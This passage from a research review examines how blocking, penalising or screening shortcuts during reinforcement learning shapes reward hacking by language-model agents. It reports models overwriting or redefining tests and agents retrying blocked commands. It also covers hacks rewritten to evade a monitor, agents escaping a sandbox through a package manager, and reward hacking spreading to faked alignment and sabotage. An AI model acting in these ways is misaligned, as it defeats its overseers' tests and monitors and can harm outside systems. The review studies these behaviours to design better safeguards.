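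The wording of a refusal also affects what agents do next. The booking tool's own message rejecting business class mentioned that an urgent business need was required, and unshielded agents often invented one. MENTOR accepted an urgent need only if the customer had stated it in the original request.

An agent may also be able to get the same result with a different command, as with the read-only test files in *ImpossibleBench*. This problem grows with the number of commands available, and a shell offers far more than a booking system.

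Letting agents revise their plans has improved safety less when a model is used to decide what to block. In OSGuard, the agent could revise a blocked action twice before the run ended. Compared with the unguarded runs, one unsafe run became safe and the guardrail stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had succeeded without it. Zhao and colleagues let agents consult forecasts but did not require them to follow the forecasts. On the digital tasks, the agents usually changed their planned action after consulting a forecast, but the change improved safety in at most 20% of cases.

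Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, measured the effect of revision separately, using their own company's guardrail. Agents carried out unsafe tool calls in 10.6% of runs with no guardrail, 7.7% with a check before each call, and 7.1% when they could also revise their plan after a refusal. Each condition had 1,600 runs, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Together, these results suggest that a refusal helps most when the rule is exact and the agent has a clear permitted alternative.

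### Counting attempts as well as violations

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) measured the rate of attempted violations as well as completed ones. Two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, had access to a simulated bank with a $1,000 limit per transfer. One version of the bank blocked forbidden transfers, and another recorded them but let them go through.

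On requests that required some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases when the bank blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases when the bank allowed them. These figures come from separate runs, so their difference is not the share of violations that blocking prevented. A developer who looked only at completed transfers in the blocking version would have missed how often the model attempted forbidden ones.

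The attempt rate gives a developer some warning of what could happen if the shield failed. To measure it, the developer has to record every refused call, including the drafts that Agent-C deletes. Counting calls can mislead, because a stuck agent may repeat the same call dozens of times. The share of tasks with at least one forbidden attempt is easier to compare across shields.

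## What do language models learn when shortcuts are removed, filtered out or penalised?

A shield added after training does not change the model's habits. During training, a developer can instead remove a shortcut, discard the rollouts that use it, or penalise those rollouts. All three methods can reduce cheating, but they give the model different feedback about the shortcut.

### One group of 16 attempts

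Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug 16 times. Four attempts repair the program and earn a reward of 1, nine fail without touching the tests and earn 0, and three take the shortcut of overwriting the tests. As in the earlier GRPO example, the push on each attempt is its reward minus the group average. The table shows the push under four ways of treating the shortcut.

| Overwriting the tests is... | Reward for overwriting | Push on overwriting | Push on honest failure | Push on honest success |
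|---|---|---|---|---|
| rewarded | 1 | +0.56 | −0.44 | +0.56 |
| unrewarded | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| penalised | −1 | −1.06 | −0.06 | +0.94 |
| screened out | none | none | −0.31 | +0.69 |

If overwriting earns no reward, training discourages it exactly as much as an honest failure, so the model has no incentive to fail honestly rather than cheat unless overwriting is penalised.

*Screening* discards flagged rollouts before the update, so training neither encourages nor discourages the three shortcuts. Removing them also raises the group average from 0.25 to 0.31. An action mask has the same effect on learning, since a masked action gets no gradient either. But a mask also prevents the action, while screening discards the rollout only after the action has happened, which would be too late if overwriting the tests did real damage.

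GRPO can also reinforce a blocked attempt, because the whole rollout gets one reward. Suppose the test file is read-only, and six of the 16 rollouts include a blocked attempt to overwrite it before the agent works on the bug. Three of those six end in an honest repair, and so does one of the other ten. The group average is still 0.25. Training reinforces each successful rollout with weight 0.75, including any blocked attempt in it, and discourages each unsuccessful one with weight 0.25. The weights for the six rollouts with a blocked attempt sum to 3 × 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = +1.5, so the model becomes more likely to try overwriting the tests, even though the attempts had no effect.

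This happens only if rollouts with a blocked attempt succeed more often than the others, perhaps by chance or because the same style of working leads to both blocked attempts and success. If they succeed equally often, the pushes cancel out. An informed shield could reverse the effect in this group by subtracting more than 0.4 from the reward for each blocked attempt, since 0.4 is the difference between the success rates of 50% and 10%.

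### Training with the loophole closed

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) compared these approaches in a later version of the experiment in which Qwen3-4B learned to replace the function run_tests(). At each of 400 training steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of 16 programming puzzles. It earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. Before training, it solved about 20% of the puzzles.

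Wong and colleagues ran each version of training with ten different random seeds. They counted a run as hacked if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level. With the loophole open and no intervention, all ten runs were hacked.

As a baseline, they also trained models with the loophole removed. In *Steering RL Training*, the team's smaller project from 2025, these models almost never exploited the loophole when it was reopened.

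This is encouraging, but only a mild test of shield dependence. The original model hardly ever tried to replace the test function, so there was little of that tendency for training to leave in place. The loophole-free puzzles also didn't mention run_tests(), so the models had little reason to try replacing it. A model that often attempts a shortcut and is repeatedly blocked might learn something different. The test also involved no further training. If training had resumed with the loophole open, the model might well have found it, as the original model did in every run.

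### Why discarding every cheat was not enough

Wong and colleagues defined a hack as an answer that passes the model's own version of the tests but fails the real ones, so they could identify every hack in this environment by running the real tests. Screening with these labels removed every hack from the updates, although a separate term that keeps the model close to its original behaviour still applied to them. Four of the ten runs still ended in hacking.

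The labels did not cover a habit that leads to hacking. The model sometimes solved the puzzle correctly and also wrote its own test function. These answers did not meet the definition of a hack, so they stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, which reinforced the habit. When the model later could not solve a puzzle, the same habit produced a hack, which screening discarded but did not discourage.

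The 16-rollout example shows how this can happen. Suppose two of the four correct answers replace the test function, as the three hacks do. The pushes on these five rollouts add up to about +1.4 under screening, +0.75 if hacks earn zero, and −1.3 if they earn −1. When hacks earn zero, the total turns negative if there are more than six of them, with correspondingly fewer honest failures, and training starts to discourage replacing the function. Under screening, extra hacks never have this effect.

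Penalties with perfect labels did better than screening in the team's 2025 experiments, which ran each method three times for 200 steps. Hacking stayed at about 0% with penalties and rose slowly to 0.9% with screening. Across all the detectors the team tried, including inaccurate ones, the final hacking rate exceeded 20% in four screening runs and one penalty run. The newer runs lasted twice as long, which may have given hacking more time to increase. With only three runs per method, the size of the penalties' advantage is uncertain.

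One advantage of screening in those experiments was that, with equally accurate detectors, models trained with it solved about two percentage points more puzzles than models trained with penalties. When a detector flags a good answer by mistake, screening only discards the answer, while a penalty teaches the model that something in it was wrong. Too much screening, however, shrinks the training data and gives any undetected hack more influence.

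The failure with perfect labels suggests that developers should label attempts as well as successful hacks. In later experiments, Wong and colleagues paired screening with a detector that flagged far more answers, to also remove many of the attempts. Such a detector is less accurate at identifying completed hacks, but may be more useful in training.

*HACKTRACE* provides more direct evidence for labelling attempts. It collected 173,561 rollouts in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve programming problems over up to three rounds, and gave each rollout two labels. The first recorded whether the final files contained a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded answer. The second recorded whether the solution passed the visible tests because of the shortcut but failed hidden ones. An agent that deletes one failing test but still fails another gets only the first label.

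The researchers then trained detectors on each label and tested how well they ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt at the same problem. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained to recognise attempts were right 96% to nearly 100% of the time. Detectors trained only on successful hacks were right between 13% and 65% of the time, because their training data labelled failed shortcuts as innocent. Such a detector could therefore penalise some failed shortcuts less than honest failures. The gap between the two kinds of detector was much smaller where the tests were read-only.

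### How large the penalty has to be

Wong and colleagues kept the 2025 penalty of 3 points, the same size as the reward for a correct solution. A detected hack therefore earned the same as a failed attempt that didn't hack, as in the unrewarded row of the 16-rollout table.

With a detector that is right 90% of the time, hacking earns 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 for honest work that succeeds 35% of the time. Hacking still earns more points than honest work on puzzles the model can't solve.

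Wong and colleagues also varied the penalty from half to twice the reward for a correct solution. Small penalties, and penalties from detectors that missed many hacks, did not reduce hacking. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed it more. However, the largest penalty could ruin training when it was scaled by the detector's score, so that even answers without hacks lost a little reward. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only incorrect answers. In one such run, nearly all the answers that the detector flagged contained no hack. Training against a detector can also teach a model to evade it, and Wong and colleagues found that this risk grew as the penalty came to dominate the reward.

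*HACKTRACE* tested a wider range of penalties. The agent earned 1 for passing the visible tests, and lost λ times a detector's score between 0 and 1. The detector scored every rollout, so even a failed shortcut could lose reward. The agent could not edit the tests, but it could write code that printed the expected outputs. The table gives results on 60 problems not used in training, averaged over several points in training.

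| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheated | All attempts that passed honestly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 28.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 27.4% |

For every row except λ = 2, the researchers mixed ordinary training problems with versions whose tests required a wrong answer, so that only a shortcut could pass. For λ = 2, they used only ordinary problems. That difference does not explain the low rate at λ = 2, because training on ordinary problems alone without a penalty produced slightly more cheating (85.1%).

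The reward mostly explains this pattern. An honest failure earns 0. When the detector is certain, a passing shortcut earns 0.5 with λ = 0.5, 0 with λ = 1, and −1 with λ = 2 (as in the penalised row of the 16-rollout table). With λ = 1, the shortcut earns slightly more than 0 if the detector is less than certain. Cheating fell sharply once the penalty made a detected shortcut clearly worse than an honest failure.

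Longer training narrowed the gap for λ = 1. Between steps 260 and 360, the agents no longer cheated in any passing solution, and 21.3% of all attempts passed honestly. The weaker penalty (λ = 0.5) still performed poorly. Basing the penalty on a different detector reduced cheating at λ = 0.5 (to 52.5%) but increased it at λ = 2 (to 15.5%), although the increase could be due to chance.

The penalty had a similar effect on the larger model, Qwen3-14B. Without it, 95.9% of the model's passing solutions were cheats, compared with 4.0% at λ = 10.

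The prompt told the agent that printing the expected outputs counted as success, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. With a neutral prompt, only 0.9% of rollouts contained a shortcut. The experiment shows that a penalty can overcome a strong tendency to cheat, even when the prompt explicitly permits cheating.

### When smaller penalties work

Penalties of less than 1 worked better in an arithmetic game. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked models to combine all the numbers in a list into an expression that equals a target. The model had to return both the file containing the problem and the file containing the code that checked the answer, so it could cheat by editing either one. In one example, a model had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It found that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 makes 175, and changed the target to 175.

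Khalifa and colleagues rewarded models for passing the check in the returned files, and separately recorded whether the models had solved the original problem. After preliminary training on examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned to cheat in 96% of its answers. The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning with a penalty of 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 for each successful hack.

All three penalties kept hacking below 20%, and larger penalties worked better. The model also kept improving at the actual puzzles. Yet a hack with a penalty of 0.25 still received a reward of 0.75, compared with 0 for a failed attempt without a hack. In *HACKTRACE*, a penalty that reduced the reward for a passing shortcut to about 0.5 had almost no effect.

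The most likely reason is that honest work succeeded more often in the arithmetic game. In the most successful version of training, the model learned to solve about 78% of puzzles honestly, so even a lightly penalised hack offered little or no advantage by the end. In *HACKTRACE*, agents passed honestly in less than a third of attempts, and half of the training problems could not be passed honestly at all. This explanation is plausible but not proven, because the two experiments also used different models and detectors. It fits the earlier calculation, in which the penalty needed to deter cheating depends on how often honest work succeeds.

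The detector in the arithmetic game was also unusually simple. A model could cheat only by changing parts of the files that it had no reason to change, and an ordinary file comparison finds such changes with certainty. Developers can use the same check wherever a shortcut leaves a clear trace, but it would not catch a program that hard-codes the expected answers inside a file the model is supposed to write.

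### Making honest success more common

A developer can also make a shortcut less attractive without detecting it. Wong and colleagues replaced some of their hard puzzles with easier ones, which raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%. Without a detector, 60% of runs on the easier puzzles ended in hacking, compared with 100% on the hard ones. When hacking occurred, it started about 70 steps later on average.

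The group average helps explain this, because training encourages a successful attempt by the amount its reward exceeds that average. If three of 16 attempts succeed honestly and one hacks the tests, the average is 0.25 and the hack exceeds it by 0.75. If eight succeed honestly, the average is 0.56 and the hack exceeds it by 0.44. A model that succeeds more often early on also has more chances to learn a better method before it discovers the loophole.

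The easier puzzles seem to have prevented some hacking rather than only delaying it. When Wong and colleagues doubled the length of training to 800 steps, the final hacking rates barely changed. But models still hacked in more than half the runs, so easier problems can usefully supplement a detector but not replace it.

The researchers combined these lessons in two other environments. In one, a medical chatbot got partial credit for agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis. In the other, a model writing short biographies got extra credit for detail and learned to invent facts. The researchers used easier problems, made the detectors flag more answers, and either chose a more capable language model as the detector or switched from penalties to screening.

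For the chatbot, this reduced the hacking rate by 22 to 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. For the biographies, the result depended heavily on the detector. Using a capable language model to check the answers reduced hacking by 86 points. Using a detector based on the internal states of the model writing them reduced it by only 9 points, because it flagged only about 30% of the invented biographies produced during training.

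### Filtering examples before reinforcement learning

Before starting reinforcement learning, developers often train a model to imitate a stronger model's answers. This step is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Khalifa and colleagues used about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping only those that passed the check in the returned files. About 1.2% of the answers had passed by cheating.

That small share had a large effect. Without the fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was not one of them. With the fine-tuning, it cheated in 96% of its answers. It also learned its method from the examples, almost always rewriting the checking code as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat without any examples, changed the target number instead.

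The researchers then removed every cheating answer from the examples and repeated the reinforcement learning, with the loophole open and no penalty. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and this was the model that solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Filtering the examples before reinforcement learning therefore worked much better here than screening during reinforcement learning did for Wong and colleagues.

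Removing examples of the shortcut before fine-tuning stops the model from learning from them, so it may never try the shortcut often enough to be rewarded for it. Screening starts later, when the model is already exploring the loophole, and it misses related habits. But removing the examples helps only if they are the main source of the shortcut. Qwen3-4B discovered the test-function loophole with no such examples, and two of the models in the arithmetic game also learned to cheat on their own.

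The filter may also need to be nearly perfect. In a further experiment on smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that cheated from 5% to 20%. The models started hacking earlier when the share was larger, but even 5% was enough to make most of them hack.

### Does the model learn to avoid other shortcuts?

A penalty for one shortcut would be more useful if it also made the model less likely to use others. Khalifa and colleagues tested for this effect on HumanEval, a standard set of short Python problems. They showed the model some of the tests and had another language model judge whether each passing solution cheated, typically by hard-coding the visible answers. This shortcut differs from the one in the arithmetic game, which was rewriting the checking code.

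Before this training, 3% of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions on HumanEval used a cheat. That share rose to 38% after the model learned to hack the arithmetic game, but only to 15% when it was trained with the largest penalty. On harder problems from LeetCode, the penalty reduced cheating from 14% to 3%. No penalty applied during these tests, so part of what the model had learned carried over to new tasks. However, the penalised model still cheated five times as often on HumanEval as the original model.

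Learning to hack can also affect behaviour unrelated to tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes Claude models that learned to hack coding tasks and then, in other settings, pretended to agree with their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code for safety research. Penalising accurately labelled hacks during training limited this spread. The penalty presumably helps by keeping the model from learning to hack, in which case closing the loopholes might work as well.

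### Training with a safety prompt and testing without it

A safety prompt is a weaker protection than a shield because it makes unsafe behaviour less likely but not impossible. A developer can use the prompt in training and then remove it, as Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did with VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. The unsafe behaviour they studied was helping with harmful requests, not cheating on tests.

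During training, Latif and colleagues used a system prompt to tell the model to assess each request, refuse harmful ones and help with the rest. They added the prompt because if a model always gives an unsafe answer to a difficult request, there is no safe answer to reinforce. Another language model scored the answers, and the reward favoured refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones.

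Latif and colleagues trained the model with evolution strategies, which try many slightly altered copies of a model and move its weights towards the copies that score best. An extra term, called an anchor, pulled the weights back towards their original values. They then removed the safety prompt and had each model answer each of 200 harmful requests eight times.

| Training, all with the safety prompt | Unsafe answers without the prompt | Accuracy on 200 maths problems |
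|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| Evolution strategies | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Evolution strategies with anchor | 9.9% | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |

The anchored version gave about a third fewer unsafe answers than the original model, with almost no loss of mathematical performance. The improvement therefore did not depend on the prompt being present. But the prompt can't fully explain the improvement, because the version without the anchor used the same prompt and improved only slightly, which could be due to chance.

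The comparison with GRPO is also hard to interpret. GRPO trained on 1,000 requests and generated 19,200 answers, while evolution strategies trained on 30 requests and generated 90,000. Latif and colleagues ran each method once, on one model, and used the same language model to score answers in training and in the final test. They had also checked earlier experiments on the same 200 test requests, which could have influenced their choices.

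Latif and colleagues did not train an otherwise identical model without the prompt, so the effect of removing it is unknown. They tested the models with the prompt during development, but with different requests and settings, so those tests do not isolate its effect either.

The arithmetic game shows how closely a model can tie a behaviour to a prompt. Khalifa and colleagues told two models during training that they could override the checking code, and both did so in nearly every answer. When the researchers removed that instruction for testing, the cheating almost disappeared. Refusals learned under a safety prompt could also disappear when the prompt is removed, although the anchored model kept at least some of its improvement.

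## Which lessons carry over to agents in open-ended software environments?

Most of the evidence on shield dependence comes from small networks that learned a game or a flight path from scratch. A coding agent that can run any command in a shell differs from those networks in four ways.

| | Shielded learner in a game or simulator | Language-model agent with a shell |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | A short list, or a few numbers such as a steering angle | Any command the agent can write |
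| Model of the environment | Known, or learned for a small set of states | None that covers the operating system, the installed programs and the network |
| Unsafe states | The designer can list them | Whether an action does harm depends on context |
| Starting policy | Learned from nothing | A pretrained model that already knows both the shortcut and the rule against it |

The models that Koenighofer and colleagues describe have a finite number of states and can leave out details that don't affect safety, but in a shell it is hard to say which details those are. In one simulated task from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a user asked the agent to investigate duplicate notifications. The agent looked through a running service's settings, found a secret token and used it to read Slack messages as if it were that service. Reading settings is an ordinary part of debugging. The violation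 was using the token without the user's permission, which a list of forbidden commands would not capture.

The last row of the table may matter most, because a language model has already been trained on text about file permissions and test tampering when reinforcement learning begins. It can therefore find a forbidden shortcut quickly and also identify it as forbidden.

An agent that recognises a rule may still break it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test got out of a closed sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigation also found that an agent asked to recreate a software package had exploited a flaw in its testing interface to reach the original code. The agent asked itself whether this was allowed and concluded, "We just need solve. Fine." It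 copied the code into its submission and received a high reward.

### Seven lessons rated

In this table, a lesson is "supported" if experiments on language models back it, "plausible" if it rests mainly on analogy with smaller networks, and "doubtful" if it depends on a condition that language-model agents probably don't meet.

| Lesson | Standing for language-model agents |
|---|---|
| Blocked actions teach no aversion | Plausible |
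| A policy should be tested with its shield off | Supported |
| Attempts should be counted | Supported |
| A shield used in training should stay on in deployment | Plausible |
| Penalties reach only what is detected | Supported for the training signal, but too strong for its effects |
| Masking speeds learning | Doubtful |
| Formal guarantees hold | Doubtful for a shell, supported for a few fixed tools |

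### Learning from a block

A direct test of the first lesson would start with a model that often attempts a shortcut, block the shortcut throughout training and then remove the block. The closest experiments have mixed results. Models trained with the run_tests() loophole closed rarely used it later, but the model they started from had rarely tried it either. In other experiments, hacking still emerged in some runs even though every cheating rollout was discarded, which withholds feedback much as a mask does.

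Pretraining could change the outcome, because a language model can connect a "permission denied" message with rules it learned in pretraining. But the message can also lead the model to look for another route. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that when something blocked Claude Mythos Preview during training, the model sometimes escalated its own access within its environment.

### Testing without the shield, and keeping it in use

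Safeguards can hide most of what a model is inclined to do. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during hacking exercises. The rate of compromise could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt. A test with those protections on would be a poor measure of how the model behaves without them.

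Protections can also make two models look more alike than they are. OpenAI placed models in realistic workplace applications and measured how often they caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments or data leaks. Some runs included instructions about when to ask the user for approval. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, was 18.8% without the instructions and 8.0% with them. For GPT-6 Astra, it was 3.4% and 3.0%. Sol's rate was less than three times Astra's with the instructions, but more than five times Astra's without them.

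Another OpenAI test shows why attempts matter. In the coding tool Codex, a second model called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox and can refuse them. OpenAI started each test run just after a refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command. It exploited weaknesses in the reviewer's configuration in 0.3% of cases, so a developer who counted only those cases would have missed nearly all the attempts.

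Testers sometimes deliberately switch safeguards off. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters disabled. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm.

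These findings are good reasons to keep safeguards on in deployment. The lesson from robotics is also based on shield dependence, which these tests don't measure because they don't compare models trained with and without a shield.

Developers often can't keep the exact training shield in deployment. A deployed coding agent has to write tests and download packages, so its developer must replace read-only files and a closed network with something that judges each action, such as Auto-review. The new shield has different gaps from the one the agent trained under.

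### What a penalty reaches

A penalty changes only the reward of rollouts that a detector flags. Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, and the component flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough for them to count as a severe problem. The monitor did not reliably catch models that completed only the graded part of a task, or a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. It also classified one failed hack as merely inefficient tool use.

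Anthropic then had Claude Mythos Preview rewrite detectable hacks to make them harder to spot. A single rewrite never brought a hack below the threshold for a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning, it got about 40% of the hacks below that threshold. This is a harsher test than ordinary training, because Anthropic does not train its models directly against the monitor.

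A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic tested new reasoning-reading monitors on transcripts of its own security incidents. The monitors missed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Monitors that blocked actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour.

An agent that cheats without being detected can earn the full reward. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and probed their network settings. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behaviour, and thinks it may have contributed to the incident.

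A penalty can still affect behaviour outside the rollouts it is applied to. In the arithmetic game, it also reduced cheating on other programming problems. OpenAI tested for the same kind of transfer in GPT-6 Astra, which was penalised in training whenever it cheated or acted without authorisation. The researchers took the hardest tasks from a set of hacking exercises and hid a second copy of the answer in a nearby, off-limits service. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

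OpenAI did not train Astra on copies of this test, which makes the result encouraging. But the two models' training differed in many ways, from pretraining data to grading, so the penalty may not explain the difference. Astra also reasoned more about how it would be graded or monitored on this test than in simulated everyday coding work, and its reasoning often raised the possibility that the task was impossible by design. In another test, where a warning such as "access denied" stood in the way, Astra still looked for a way round it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

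### Faster learning and formal guarantees

Masking sped up learning in μRTS by removing useless choices. But a pretrained model already avoids most useless choices, so blocking a few dangerous commands hardly narrows its search. Blocking them may even slow learning by removing the easiest source of reward, as in the lava worlds.

Blocking a shortcut could still help a model learn the intended task, because the model would practise the task instead of cheating. Penalties had this effect in *HACKTRACE*, but they helped by changing which behaviour earned reward, so the result does not show that a mask would make exploration faster.

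Formal guarantees transfer best to agents with a few fixed tools, such as the customer-service agents that Agent-C shields. If an agent has a shell, a proof would have to cover every program the agent can reach.

A classical shield loses its guarantee when the environment does something the shield's model rules out. The sandbox in the Hugging Face incident failed in the same way, even though OpenAI had tested and validated it. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal package manager that did, and they got out by combining previously unknown flaws in that service. Unlike in the classical case, an agent with shell access can search for ways to break the model's assumptions.

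### How laboratories repair environments and penalise exploits

When Anthropic detects reward hacking during training, it believes the right response is to find and fix the cause, such as a faulty reward or a weakness in the environment. Its checks before training found many problems but missed some. Anthropic also reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. After the freeze in April 2026, each repaired environment needed a new certification before it could return.

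Fixing an environment does not undo what a model has already learned from it. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the environments and resumed from a version of the model that had not learned these habits.

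Anthropic also uses penalties. After problems in early internal use of Mythos Preview, it added environments that tempt the model to take extra privileges, delete things destructively or go beyond its task, and penalise it for doing so. These environments give no reward for finishing a task, so the model gains nothing by misbehaving more discreetly. Some begin after the misbehaviour and train the model to admit it and avoid making matters worse. Unlike the shielded drone, the model therefore gets practice at recovering from a bad position.

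OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward an agent for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The Hugging Face incident gave the company a reason to do this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

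Anthropic has also started to use blocking in training. It first built a classifier for evaluations that detects attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. It then added a similar classifier to higher-risk training environments, modified to avoid rewarding the model for evading it. Any informed shield could create this incentive for evasion. If ending the task reduces the agent's reward, training favours whatever the classifier misses. Discarding the blocked rollouts would remove the penalty for being caught, but an undetected escape could still earn reward.

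The laboratories made many of these changes together, so their reports can't separate the effect of repairing environments from the effect of penalising exploits.

### Read-only tests, a closed network and a penalty

Suppose a developer trains the coding agent with read-only tests, no connection to the outside world and a penalty for each detected attempt to cheat.

| Measure | What it prevents | What gets past it | What it teaches |
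|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only tests | Changing the test files | Code that special-cases the tested inputs or redefines "equal" | Nothing against the attempt, and possibly a habit of trying if such rollouts succeed |
| Closed network | Downloading a ready-made fix, or reaching outside systems | Fixes left in the project's history, and flaws in services inside the network | Nothing against looking up answers when the network is open |
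| Penalty on detected attempts | Nothing until the agent has learned from it | Cheating that the detector misses | Avoiding detected attempts, and perhaps similar ones |

The block and the penalty can complement each other. The system can log each blocked attempt to change a test file, which gives the developer a nearly perfect detector for those attempts. Special-casing triggers no block, so the developer needs another model or a person to judge the code.

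The two kinds of cheating also need penalties of different sizes. A blocked write earns nothing by itself, so the penalty only has to outweigh any higher success rate among rollouts that attempt one. In the earlier group of 16, that meant a penalty above 0.4. Special-casing still earns a reward of 1. If the agent has no chance of fixing the bug, and the detector catches 90% of special-casing but wrongly flags 10% of honest work, the penalty must exceed 1/(0.9 − 0.1) = 1.25. A penalty large enough to deter blocked writes could therefore be too small to deter special-casing.

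At a penalty of 1.25, false alarms reduce an honest agent's reward by an average of 0.125 per attempt. If the developer also offered a reward of 0.1 for stopping and reporting that the bug can't be fixed, an agent that maximises reward would give up on every bug it thought it had less than a 22.5% chance of fixing. The developer could avoid this by including some tasks that are deliberately impossible and rewarding stopping only on those.

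Designers of a closed network need to be careful about anything the agent can still reach. In the Hugging Face incident, agents used the package manager to get out of the network and to exchange discoveries with agents working on separate tasks. Installing the necessary packages before the task begins would remove the need for agents to reach the package manager.

The prompt should state the rule too. Anthropic recommends writing "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if a network misconfiguration makes the description false. OpenAI reports results from simulated security challenges that AISI ran on GPT-6 Astra. The model acted out of scope in 60 of 499 runs when the prompt did not mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the prompt more explicitly ruled it out.

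### Comparing models with and without the block

A researcher could test whether the agent depends on these blocks by training copies of one model under different conditions, then running each copy with and without the blocks (a *train-by-run comparison*). One copy would train with only the blocks, one with only the penalty, and one with both. A fourth would train with the shortcuts open and rewarded. This fourth copy would probably learn to cheat, so almost any other copy would look safe if compared only with it.

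The starting model also has to attempt the shortcuts fairly often, or the blocks will have nothing to stop. Preliminary training on a few cheating examples, like the o4-mini answers in the arithmetic game, could produce a model that does. Each condition needs several training runs, because outcomes varied between runs of the same method in Wong and colleagues' experiments. For each combination, the researcher would record how many tasks included an attempt, how many attempts succeeded and how many bugs the agent fixed honestly.

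Switching off the blocks must not give the agent access to real systems. The test files can be made writable in a disposable copy of the project, and the "internet" can be another language model that writes plausible replies to the agent's requests. The outer sandbox stays closed in every condition. AISI tested Astra this way. Astra submitted malicious code and created fake identities, but OpenAI notes that other models simulated every tool call and that Astra could not reach any real system.

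Anthropic's rules for outside testers suggest further precautions. Before a run, testers should confirm that the task is solvable and that the sandbox is sealed. They should also ask the model to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. This test should be closely supervised and ideally take place inside a second sandbox. During the run, a monitor given the permitted scope should end the exercise as soon as the agent leaves it. In a train-by-run comparison, the monitor would have to allow the simulated shortcuts and step in only when the agent tries to breach the outer sandbox.

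The simulation also has to be convincing. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks up to the last turn, let a new model continue, and had a language model simulate the tools' responses. When Astra was the new model, a judge model comparing a replay with the original picked the replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, against 50% for random guessing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

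It isn't clear how such awareness affects behaviour. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, two newer models took harmful actions in roughly 30% of runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might have behaved better if they had believed it was real, or they might have used the same reasoning to excuse a real attack.

Comparing copies is less vulnerable to this problem than measuring any single rate, as long as every copy recognises the simulation equally often. The researcher would need to check that, because training under a block could change how often a copy recognises it. For example, an agent that has seen read-only tests thousands of times might treat writable ones as a trap. Varying which harmless files are writable during training would make the change less conspicuous.
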